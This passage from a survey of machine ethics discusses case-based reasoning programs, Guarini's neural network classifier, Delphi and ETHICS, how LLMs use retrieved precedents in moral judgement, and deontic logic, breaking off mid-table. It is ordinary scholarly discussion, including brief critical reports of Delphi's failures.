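Richer descriptions can mislead retrieval in another way. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) discusses two dilemmas in which a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests. In one, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, you can throw a guest onto the bomb. People generally approve of the first act but not the second. The two stories share almost all their details, so someone who knows only one will probably recall it when they encounter the other, and copying its verdict would give the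 wrong answer.

### Principles that get their meaning from cases

SIROCCO, McLaren's program for professional ethics, retrieves principles as well as cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) starts from the difficulty of applying an abstract principle by deduction. For example, engineers have a duty to put public safety first, but that principle does not specify how small a risk must be before an engineer may keep quiet about it. McLaren thinks it is difficult or even impossible to write an intensional definition of such a principle, which would state the conditions under which it applies.

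Experts nevertheless manage to apply these principles. When they explain a decision, they link a principle to particular facts in the case. McLaren treats these links as an extensional definition, which defines a term by its instances. Someone who wants to know what "public safety first" requires can look at the facts to which experts have applied it. Blass (2018) makes the related point in *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary users may be unable to state a norm with all its exceptions but can give examples of when it applies and when it does not, as most people could for white lies.

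McLaren tested whether the links help to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. SIROCCO did better than both a version of itself without the information in the links and a program that searched the full text. This is good evidence that experts' past applications of a principle help to find where it is relevant, but the test did not cover verdicts, which users of the program decide for themselves.

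The extensional account also has a limit, as the promise example shows. The decided cases in that example fitted two conflicting total standards, so a finite list of instances may not determine what a principle requires in every new case.

A recent successor, ProEthica, uses a language model to do much of the work of describing cases. It draws on opinions from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The board has published more than 650 opinions since it was created in 1954. According to *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics*, the program divides each case into nine components, including roles, principles and actions, so that a user can see which of them made two cases similar. In a test on 119 cases, methods based on these components were 3 to 8 times as likely as random selection to find a precedent that the board had cited.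 The success rate could still be low. If random selection found a cited precedent 3% of the time, the best method would find one 24% of the time.

### Mapping the similarities and differences

Truth-Teller kept the differences between two cases separate instead of combining them into one number, as a distance does. One of its comparisons involves Victor, a young lawyer who must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, and Terry, a children's baseball coach who discovers that his star player is over the age limit and must decide whether to report him.

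The program first aligned the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to expect that everyone follows the rules. These reasons differ, but both fall under fairness, so the program matched them. Terry also has a reason that Victor lacks, which is to set an example of honesty for children.

Truth-Teller then compared the strength of the matched reasons. A reason counted as stronger if its consequences were more critical, or if it was better in at least one other respect (trust, duty, altruism or support from a principle) and worse in none. Fairness was stronger in Victor's case, because a client relies on a lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach. The program's written comparison included an argument from this difference that Victor had the better case for telling the truth, and an argument from Terry's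 further reasons for the opposite conclusion, but did not choose between them.

Five professional ethicists, including Strong, graded 20 of these comparisons and two written by people on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told which were which. The program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts beat one of the human ones on all three measures. The gap between people and the program is uncertain because there were only two human texts, on different pairs of cases.

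The ethicists' criticisms are more informative than their grades. Several complained that the program's analyses never covered what would follow if the facts were different. They also questioned some of its matches, such as grouping Victor's professional status with his financial gain because both produce a benefit. Almost any two reasons match under a very general heading, but a very specific one would have hidden the connection between Victor's duty to his client and Terry's duty to the other teams.

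### Carrying over the verdict

MoralDM also made decisions. It combined a set of rules with a program that aligns the relations in two stories, such as who causes what, and gives less weight to surface details. In one dilemma, a convoy of food trucks is on its way to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a second camp will save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp will die. People in the original study tended not to divert it. MoralDM already had a stored decision not to move road-safety funds from an area where they save 50 lives a year to one where they would save 200. It matched diverting the convoy with moving the funds, so it decided not to divert the convoy.

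When several stored cases were similar enough, MoralDM chose the option that most of them supported. If the comparison and the rules gave different answers, it followed the rules.

In the first experiment, MoralDM matched people's usual decisions on all 8 dilemmas. The rules supplied the right answer on the three where the comparisons failed. In the second experiment, the whole program and the comparisons alone were each right on 11 of 12 dilemmas, and the rules alone were right on 8. For example, no rule covered a dilemma about giving up Israeli settlements, but the program could compare it with one about a nature reserve that people refused to trade away.

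These scores are less impressive than they look. "Right" means only that the program agreed with most people in the original studies. Blass and Forbus report that "do nothing" was the right answer to every dilemma available to them except eight trolley-like problems. If those dilemmas include the 12 in the second experiment, as they appear to, a program that always answered "do nothing" would have got all 12 right.

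In a third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether storing more cases improved the program's comparisons, using every possible selection from the 8 dilemmas. As the number of stored cases grew, correct answers became more common and failures to answer became rarer. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25% of decisions, but this change was not statistically significant.

Blass and Forbus tried to solve the problem of misleading details by merging similar cases. A merged case keeps the facts that its members share, and gives less weight to those found in only a few. They tested this on four pairs of easily confused dilemmas, including the two with the bomb. Retrieving from merged cases worked as well as comparing the new dilemma with every stored one. It gave the right answer to each of the eight dilemmas when the other seven were in the collection. Retrieving from unmerged cases was less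 accurate once the collection contained five or more. However, the test favoured all these methods because the program rejected any match that implied something already known to be false, so its only possible error was failing to answer.

A verdict may also need to be adapted to the new case. In the promise example, someone might carry over "permissible" from case A to a similar case with a larger loss, but add that the promise-breaker should pay compensation. Ross's view that an outweighed promise still counts would support this. A program that stores only "permissible" or "impermissible" cannot record that condition.

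### Storing the result

The program also needs a rule for which of its decisions to keep as precedents. Hatalis and colleagues propose adding a case when its usefulness passes a threshold, where usefulness depends partly on how novel the case is and how well its solution worked. This works for machine repair, where someone can test whether the machine starts, but a moral verdict can't be tested that way. MoralDM stored the decisions that matched those of the people in the studies, so it relied on their judgments to determine which decisions were right.

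Storing a bad verdict can change later ones. For example, a case in which someone gives warning in time but causes a serious loss and makes money is coded as (0, 1, 1, 1). Its nearest decided case is B, at a distance of 2, so the program classifies it as impermissible. If the program had stored X as permissible, X would be the nearest case, at a distance of 1, and the verdict would change to "permissible".

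One remedy, deleting cases that disagree with their neighbours, can discard useful evidence. The neighbours B and C have opposite verdicts and differ only in whether the promise-breaker gains money, so deleting either would remove the collection's best evidence that the money matters.

### Precedents for language models

Many developers try to control how language models behave by writing general principles. In constitutional AI, for example, a model uses a list of principles to judge and improve its own answers during training. Feng and colleagues propose adding a repository of cases, and they tried out the first stages of building one for legal advice. They collected 33 questions that people might ask a model, many of them from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified details that should affect the answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company that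 sells user data, these included whether children play the games and where the company operates. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question by changing such details. In the last stage, members of the public would rate possible responses, which range from a refusal to specific advice.

The experts help with the problem of description because they point out facts that a user may not think to mention. The public ratings are harder to interpret. If half the raters want a refusal and half want specific advice, averaging their ratings gives a compromise that none of them chose.

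*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on legal theory to explain how cases and principles could work together. Caputo compares a model guided by training data to a judge guided by precedents. The training data or precedents may support several answers, and the judge must then turn to considerations such as justice or policy. Caputo connects constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges interpret the law through principles, and connects case repositories with Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

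The comparison with legal precedent is more convincing for a model that consults a repository of cases than for one that has only been trained, because a judge can name the precedent she relied on and a lawyer can argue that it differs from the current case in some important way.

A model given precedents may not use them well. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* on requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. They wrote 65 that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied under the written policy. They showed each request with three near-copies as past cases, and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of those cases.

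In one refund request, the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. The researchers then added three cases that did not deserve a refund, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when these cases were labelled "deny" and in all six when they were labelled "approve".

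The table gives the average effects in percentage points. The first column of figures is the change in approvals when the recorded decisions switch from "deny" to "approve". The second is the change when cases that deserve approval replace cases that deserve denial, with no decisions shown.

| Model | Effect of recorded decisions | Effect of facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
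| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

A judge bound by precedent should often follow a recorded decision. Here, though, the models were instructed to apply the written criteria, and many of the recorded decisions contradicted those criteria. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. The effect mostly disappeared when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, so the model was responding to close similarity between the past cases and the request it was deciding, not to just any example.

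The facts of the decided cases had a more surprising effect, since deserving cases made all the models less likely to approve the new request. Having only ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience next to having none. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to what the new request lacks compared with the deserving cases, or that the deserving cases may simply raise the models' standard for approval. The first would resemble a lawyer distinguishing a precedent, while the second would be a bias. The results do not show which explanation is right.

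Even correct precedents can make a strong model worse. Three people used the written policy to judge 40 of the requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with their consensus in 94.9% of its decisions when it saw no past cases. When a search program supplied similar cases with the right decisions attached, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for Sol and 19.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. The requests were close calls about refunds, and the past cases were written for the experiment, so the figures may not carry over to moral questions. But according to Yao and colleagues, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang found that past decisions brought verdicts closer to the correct ones than general rules did in most of the communities they studied.

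### Does an analogy rely on a hidden rule?

The legal theorist Scott Brewer argued that a good legal analogy includes a deduction. A judge notices that two cases seem alike and proposes a rule that would explain why. She tests the rule against other cases, asks what could justify it, and then deduces the verdict in the new case from it. For Thomson's violinist, the rule might be that nobody has to use their body to keep another person alive if force created the dependence. Brewer's supporters can ask how, without a rule, anyone knows that the force matters and the violinist's musical talent does not.

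The philosopher Bruce Waller gave a similar account of moral analogies. He thought the most plausible reason we accept the verdict on the violinist is that we accept a principle, and consistency requires us to apply the same principle to pregnancy. Trudy Govier objected that this makes the violinist story unnecessary, because anyone who already accepts the principle could apply it to pregnancy directly. The story persuades people because they are often surer of the verdict than of any principle that would explain it.

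The nearest-case calculation is the kind of working model that Guarini cites against Brewer. A defender of Brewer could answer that "follow the verdict on the nearest case" is a rule without exceptions that, together with the distances, entails the verdict on X. The rule contains no moral terms, but whoever set the weights made a moral judgment that a serious loss matters twice as much as a warning.

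We can also rewrite the program's verdicts as rules about promises. With four factors there are only 16 possible cases, so we could list the verdict on each. The program works without this list, and the list would change if we added another precedent, but writing it out would help us check the program. For example, it would show that breaking a promise is impermissible when the only factor present is that the promise-breaker makes money, but becomes permissible if the other person also suffers a serious loss.

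Some programs are closer to Brewer's account than their builders suggest. Blass and Forbus call their merged cases "pseudo-rules" and say that their program followed the doctrine of double effect without being given it explicitly. But each solved case in their collection included a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, this is the right choice", and the conditions covered whether the harm was a means of preventing something worse. The program therefore had several worked applications of the doctrine, though not the general doctrine itself.

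Brewer seems wrong that every analogy needs a deduction from a rule, but he is right that anyone who relies on an analogy should be able to explain which similarities matter. A contributory standard can explain this even if it has exceptions. Someone could say that the use of force counts in favour of letting the person connected to the violinist disconnect herself, and that it counts in the same way in a pregnancy caused by rape. A particularist could accept this explanation of the two cases without claiming that force counts that way in every other case.

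## Training a network to sort moral cases

The nearest-case program needed a person to decide how much each factor matters. A neural network can learn this from cases labeled with verdicts, and the philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) thinks people acquire moral knowledge in much the same way. In his view, moral knowledge is a set of skills, stored in the strengths of the connections between brain cells.

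Churchland starts from the idea that a group of brain cells represents a face, a smell or an act by its pattern of activity, much as a television screen shows a newsreader by its pattern of brightness. Each cell is active to some degree, and every possible pattern is a point in a state space with one dimension for each cell. As learning adjusts the connections between cells, similar things come to produce nearby points. For example, a network that has learned to recognise faces may have one region for faces and another for everything else, with a small spot within the face region for each person it knows.

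Churchland suggests that we have a similar space for acts. It separates morally significant acts from the rest, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then lying from stealing or betrayal. At the centre of each region is a prototype, a typical instance of the category, and we understand a new act by matching it with the nearest prototype. A case is ambiguous when it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible responses. On this account, people arguing about abortion rarely deduce anything from shared premises. One side stresses how an early fetus resembles a cluster of cells, the other stresses how it resembles a baby, and each hopes to change how the other sees the fetus.

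Churchland's *Rules* (2015) gives several reasons to doubt that rules guide moral behaviour. Adult chimpanzees scold a young one that steals food from an infant, although they have no language in which to state a rule. A relative of Churchland's lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted upset children and shared out pastries fairly. A person also couldn't search thousands of rules fast enough to find the one that applies. A child who sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael judges it a theft within a second, though she may be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier.

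These are good reasons to think people seldom consult stated rules, but weaker evidence against unstated ones. Churchland's relative had used language for most of her life before the stroke, and on Mikhail's theory people apply rules they could not put into words anyway.

In *Word and Action* (2000), the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that much human expertise depends on learned examples, but argues that moral thought also needs language. In several works, he discusses an experiment in which chimpanzees learned to use one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". They could then judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, which is very hard for chimpanzees without such training. Learning a moral word may help people in a similar way. Guarini gives the example of "autonomy". Someone who doesn't know the word may see nothing in common between a rape and an enslavement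 except that both are wrong. After learning it, they can see that both stop a person from directing their own life.

In *Making Moral Space*, a reply to Churchland, Clark writes that the two share the same picture of the brain. They still disagree about the role of moral talk and the nature of morality.

Dancy wanted networks for a different purpose, to defend particularism. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had challenged particularists to explain how anyone could learn to recognise right acts if no pattern connects them. Dancy (1999) answered in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* that people can learn moral concepts from instances without relying on similarities that only a generalist could accept. He suggested that neural networks might show how this happens, which made part of the dispute testable.

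### Learning from three promises

A very small network can learn the promise example. It has one output unit and four weights, one for each factor: preventing an injury (p1), warning in time (p2), a serious loss to the other person (w1) and a gain for the promise-breaker (w2). The network classifies a case by adding the weights of the factors present. A positive total means "permissible" and a negative total means "impermissible".

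All the weights start at 0. We show the network cases A, B and C in turn and compare its answer with the decided verdict. If the answer is wrong, or the total is 0, we change the weight of each factor present in that case, adding 1 if the decided verdict is "permissible" and subtracting 1 if it is "impermissible".

| Weights after | p1 | p2 | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
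| First pass through A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

On the fourth pass, the network classifies all three cases correctly, with totals of 2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, so it stops changing. It also gives a sensible result for case X, in which someone makes money by breaking a promise and causes a serious loss. The total is −1, so the network classifies the act as impermissible, whereas the nearest-case program classified it as permissible.

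But the weight on a serious loss is positive, because the only case with a serious loss, A, was permissible. The network therefore counts the loss in the act's favour, and would classify breaking a promise as permissible when the only factor present is a serious loss to the other person. Churchland warns that a narrow or skewed set of examples produces failures like this, and the verdict on X shows that a network can classify a case correctly for the wrong reason.

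The network's verdicts also depend on its starting weights. If the weight on p1 starts at 3 instead of 0, the same procedure ends with weights of 3, 1, 0 and −2. The two networks give the same verdicts on A, B, C and X, but the decided cases don't determine a verdict on someone who prevents an injury and makes money by breaking a promise. The first network classifies this as impermissible (1 − 2 = −1) and the second as permissible (3 − 2 = 1).

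Each weight in this network works like a strong contributory standard, because a factor always adds the same amount. With a layer of hidden units between the factors and the output, the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Guarini built a network, the Moral Case Classifier, to examine Dancy's suggestion. It has 8 input units, a hidden layer of 24 units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. It classifies cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of six motives and with one or more of eight consequences. Each name, act, motive and consequence has its own vector, a list of numbers that sets the activity of the input units.

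The network receives a case one phrase at a time:

1. The vector for "Jill" activates the input units, which pass signals to the hidden units.
2. The network copies the activity of the hidden units to the context units, which serve as a working memory.
3. The vector for "kills" arrives. The hidden units combine it with the copied activity, so their new pattern reflects both phrases.
4. This continues until the last phrase, when the output unit should give 1 for "permissible" or −1 for "impermissible".

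In symbols, for each phrase:

hidden = f(W × input + U × context)

output = g(V × hidden)

Here W, U and V are tables of connection strengths, and f and g are fixed functions that keep the activity within limits. The context for each phrase is the hidden activity from the previous phrase. Training changes only W, U and V.

Guarini trained networks in two ways. In straight training, the target output is 0 until the whole case has arrived, so the network has to learn from the final verdict alone which phrases mattered. In subcase training, the network learns to classify the case as it arrives, so there can be one target after "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" and another after a consequence follows. Subcase training was always faster, and it succeeded with some networks that could not learn by straight training. This fits Churchland's remark that learners often need to master simple skills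 before more sophisticated ones.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Four of the training cases involved killing to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and four involved allowing someone to die for the same reason. The test set had 33 of each. The network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing to die as permissible, as in training. Guarini gives no overall score for the test. Because the new cases recombined familiar phrases, his results show that the network could handle new combinations, but not that it could judge a kind of act absent from its training.

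An earlier version of the network was trained on 22 cases and tested on 38 more. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, it classified the new cases relatively well but was sensitive to its training examples. If Jack's acts and Jill's acts in the training set did not match exactly, the network could become biased against men or women. It also couldn't state a principle or give a reason for any verdict.

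Another drawback of taking in a case phrase by phrase is that the order of the phrases can affect the answer. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared a network that was subject to order effects with one that was not. The network with order effects learned better and handled noisy input better. The sensitivity to order that Sinnott-Armstrong counts against human intuitions may therefore be a side effect of a useful way of learning, though the errors it causes would still be errors.

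### The classifier's state space

After training, each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units, which can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini used principal component analysis to find the directions in this space along which the cases vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. He then drew each of the 326 cases as a coloured cone whose position, size, colours and tip direction displayed the first 14 components.

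The first component neatly separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Other components reflected particular features. For example, permissible cases scored high on the fifth component if they involved freedom from an imposed burden or if the act saved many innocent lives, and higher still if they had both features. Guarini had given the network no information about which cases were similar. The similarities emerged as it learned to classify, which may be how children come to see moral similarities that nobody has taught them.

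To measure how close a case is to a group, Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the group into account. If x is the case, m the average of the group and S the table of variances and covariances that describes its spread, then:

distance = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a group's average divided by that group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is 7 units from the permissible average and 3 from the impermissible one. But its Mahalanobis distance is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 from the permissible group and 3 ÷ 1 = 3 from the impermissible group, so by this measure it is closer to the permissible cases.

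Guarini found a case like this in his network. It involved killing to gain freedom from an imposed burden, which he compares to abortion after rape. The network classified the act as impermissible, and the case's position on the first component also placed it with the impermissible cases. But it was closer by Mahalanobis distance to the permissible cases, which included allowing someone to die to escape the same kind of burden, as in Thomson's violinist story.

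This mismatch resembles the position of someone who condemns abortion after rape and accepts disconnecting the violinist, but feels that the two cases are alike. Guarini suggests that it might explain the direction in which such a person reasons. If a case they condemn lies closer to the acts they permit, they may argue from the permitted acts to a new verdict on it. The distance doesn't show that they ought to, since they might decide instead that they were wrong about the similarity. (Guarini has also studied how contrasting cases can lead someone to revise a verdict.)

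### Does the network use contributory standards?

Killing might count against an act and escaping a burden in its favor, or killing to escape a burden might count as a single, indivisible reason. Guarini tried to find out which by testing the parts separately. When he gave the network only "Jill kills Jack", which was not one of its training cases, it classified the case as impermissible. He then replaced the act with a vector the network had never been given, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and freedom from an imposed burden resulted. The network classified this case as permissible.

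The test with the blank is less conclusive than the other, because an unfamiliar vector still passes through the trained connections and may push the output one way by accident. Repeating it with many different blanks would help. Guarini's better evidence is the order of the cases along the first component. In general, cases lay further towards the impermissible end if they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people, and further towards the permissible end if they involved self-defence, freedom from a burden or the relief of extreme suffering. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if every combination of features were an indivisible whole.

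Guarini concludes that weaker contributory standards, whose force can vary, are implicit in the network's connections. To explain the mismatch in the burden case, he proposes that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, while killing outweighs freedom at the output. A difference in spread between the two groups could explain the mismatch more simply. As in the numerical example, a case on the impermissible side can have a smaller Mahalanobis distance from the permissible group if that group is more spread out. Guarini rules out an imbalance in the number of burden cases, but groups of equal size can still differ in spread.

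One particularist answer comes from Dancy, who objects to asking what a feature contributes by itself. Whether a promise counts at all depends on other facts, such as whether the person can keep it, so the question has no answer if we set aside every other relevant fact. Guarini replies that we should set aside the other contributing features but keep the enabling conditions, the facts that allow a feature to count. He admits that this works only if no feature both contributes and enables another feature to contribute.

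Under Dancy's moderate holism, a feature can also count for or against an act by default, though circumstances can cancel or reverse its effect. Guarini thinks that stronger forms of holism leave a learner with nothing to carry over from old cases to new ones. A speaker at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, similarly concluded that neither hand-written programs nor neural networks could work if radical particularism were true, but that both are compatible with its weakest version.

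In the dispute over moderate holism, Dancy proposes that a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default. Guarini tests this with a story about people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in the entrance. To escape, they must kill him in one version, wound him gravely in another, and only ask him to make an effort in a third. The killing seems morally more like the wounding than like the request, even if all three acts are permissible. This makes sense if killing still counts against the act when the lives saved outweigh it. Many people first suppose that saving everyone cancels the objection to killing, so they need an explanation of why it still counts. If Guarini is right, a feature can need explaining even when it keeps its default direction.

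A particularist can best reply that the result depends on the training data. If whoever labelled the cases always counted self-defence in an act's favour, the network would learn that pattern whether or not morality contains it. A network with hidden units can also learn that a feature counts for an act in some cases and against it in others. If a warning usually favoured "permissible" in cases about promises, but favoured "impermissible" when it amounted to a threat, the network would learn the exception with suitable training. Howard and Muntean's *Artificial Moral Cognition* presents its neural-network model as an illustration of particularism. A network can therefore learn to count a feature the same way in every case or to vary it with context, and the choice of cases largely determines which it learns.

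People's own verdicts are better evidence of how they judge. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Researchers began with a simple model of these choices and added features until its predictions were about as accurate as a neural network's. This suggests a readable list of considerations can capture most of what a network learns from such data, at least when the same few features appear in every case.

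The list may be much longer in ordinary life. In the earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for a person to reason with. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, though a computer might use it easily. He calculates that the Debian operating system, with over 200 million lines of code, would fill about 1,000 volumes. If morality has an unsurveyable pattern, generalists would be right that the pattern exists, but particularists would be right that people do not reason from it.

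### ETHICS and Delphi

Guarini had to choose every feature himself, but a language model can take a case written in ordinary English. Researchers first train the model to predict words in a large body of text, and can then train it further on labelled moral cases. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for this purpose. They left out genuine dilemmas and kept cases on which annotators largely agreed.

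The table gives percentages for ALBERT-xxlarge, the model with the highest average score in the experiments. In the first three parts, the model got credit for a group of related questions only if it answered all of them correctly.

| Part of ETHICS | What the model had to decide | Chance | Test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently is a good one | 6.3 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
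| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | 6.3 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Virtue | Which character trait a person shows | 8.2 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 50.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

The low scores for justice and deontology are partly due to the scoring, which gave credit only when a model answered all four questions in a group correctly. A model that got each question right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole group right about 60% of the time. The hard test also exaggerates the models' weakness, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose examples that models found difficult. Even so, ALBERT's drop on commonsense morality from 85.1% to 59.0%, not far above chance, suggests that it had relied partly on cues that the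 hard examples lacked.

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a language model called Delphi on far more data. They combined part of ETHICS with other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million moral judgments. Delphi had 11 billion adjustable weights and could classify an act, answer a yes-or-no question or identify the worse of two acts. People who checked its answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for the general model GPT-3, which had received no examples.

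Delphi often responded well to a change in circumstances. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is acceptable, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong. It also judged that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. Contributory standards could explain these verdicts, with the child's life outweighing the bear's but not the lives of a city's people.

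When the team put Delphi online, the public soon found worse answers. Users asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, and the answer was yes. Delphi also ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. In the genocide question, the phrase "if it made everybody happy" had apparently outweighed everything before it. The test cases came from the same collections as the training data, and few people who write ordinary moral examples would think of such a question, so high scores on those cases had done little to reveal the problem.

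Small changes in wording have exposed similar weaknesses in other moral classifiers. In one experiment, a classifier judged 99.8% of its original cases correctly. Changing as few as three to five words, in ways that should have reversed the verdict, reduced its accuracy to as little as 51%. Adding words that hinted at a particular verdict reduced it to 77%.

### What general language models do now

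Users no longer need to train a special model to get moral verdicts. They can describe a case to a general language model and ask whether the act was wrong. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, observe that such models increasingly learn when queried, not only during training. A user can therefore add a definition or a precedent to the question, whereas Guarini would have had to retrain his network. Developers still shape the verdicts in advance by training the models on people's ratings of their answers and on written principles.

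General models soon overtook the specially trained ones on clear cases. In 2023 Sergey Rodionov and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better on ETHICS than earlier models had. They concluded that learning common human values is not the hard problem for AI ethics. That seems right for the cases in ETHICS, which its makers chose because people agree about them.

A good score is harder to define where people disagree. In 2025 Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven language models more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's users. The five newer models in Madur's experiment agreed much more often. The two results are not directly comparable, because Madur asked for one of two verdicts, while the forum also lets people blame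 both sides or neither.

Agreement with a crowd may also be the wrong standard for advice. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. On average they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings are good evidence that the advice was persuasive and well written, but weaker evidence that its verdicts were right, since readers who share the model's mistakes would rate those highly too.

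Models can also do well when a written standard determines the correct answer, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on the refund requests that Yao and colleagues studied, but moral cases rarely come with such a standard.

### Predicting verdicts and making them

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole idea behind Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Delphi learned which labels annotators had given to descriptions of acts, so its answers are predictions of what such people would say, but it phrased them as judgments, such as "it's wrong". A judgment that an act is wrong is a claim about what people ought to do, and no number of facts about what people say can establish that. Talat and colleagues also objected that combining many people's answers hides their disagreements and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the result.

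Jiang and colleagues replied, in a revised version of their paper and in public statements, that Delphi describes people's moral judgments and should not serve as a moral authority. They acknowledged that it mainly reflects the views of US crowdworkers and has biases. But they argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so researchers need to find out how to make those systems aware of human norms. They also cited a method John Rawls proposed in 1951, which builds an account of ethics from the considered judgments of competent people.

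The appeal to Rawls supports Delphi less than its developers suggest. Rawls wanted judgments from people who knew the relevant facts, had thought carefully and had nothing to gain from the answer. Crowdworkers who label short descriptions for pay may have done none of that thinking. Rawls also looked for principles that would explain the judgments, which Delphi's training does not do.

Talat and colleagues are right that an accurate prediction can be a bad verdict. If most annotators condemned an act out of prejudice, Delphi would predict their judgment accurately by answering "it's wrong", and anyone who followed its advice would share their mistake. Calling Delphi's answers descriptions prevents this only if people use them that way, as a sociologist could to study what Americans think about lying. But Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi as part of other AI systems, where it helped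 steer a story-writing program away from immoral content. There its output affects what the program writes, so it needs the same checks as any other verdict.

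## Deducing the verdict from principles

Delphi's developers could judge its reliability only by testing it on more cases, because the network contains no stated rule from which its verdicts follow. In a deductive system, someone writes down a moral rule and the facts of a case, and anyone can check each step from these to the verdict. Logicians need a notation for obligation to carry out this kind of deduction.

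### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic adds an operator, O, to ordinary logic. O(a) means that act a is required. We can define the other two verdicts from it:

- F(a), "a is impermissible", means O(¬a): not doing a is required.
- P(a), "a is permissible", means ¬O(¬a): not doing a is not required.

To interpret these operators, logicians consider all the ways the world could go and pick out the ideal ones, in which everyone does as they should. An act is required if it happens in every ideal world, impermissible if it happens in none, and permissible if it happens in at least one. The standard system, KD, also assumes that whatever is required is permissible. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the example of a student who must submit an assignment. In KD it follows that the student may submit it, but in ordinary first-order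 logic we would have to add that step as a separate premise.

KD has trouble with duties that arise when someone has already broken another duty. Consider four statements:

1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise for breaking it.
3. If you break it, you ought to apologise.
4. You break it.

The first two imply that you ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that you ought to. KD does not allow both, so four sensible statements contradict one another. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described this problem in 1963. Later systems solve it with a conditional operator, O(b/a), which means that b is required given a. They rank worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. In the best worlds, you keep your promise and don't apologise, but among the worlds where you break it, the best are those where you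 apologise.

### Deriving a verdict on a broken promise

Suppose Sam has promised to help his neighbour move house. On the morning of the move, a landlord offers him £200 to mend a balcony railing instead, and he accepts. We call his act s and apply the total standard "breaking a promise for gain is wrong", which fits all three decided cases in the promise example.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
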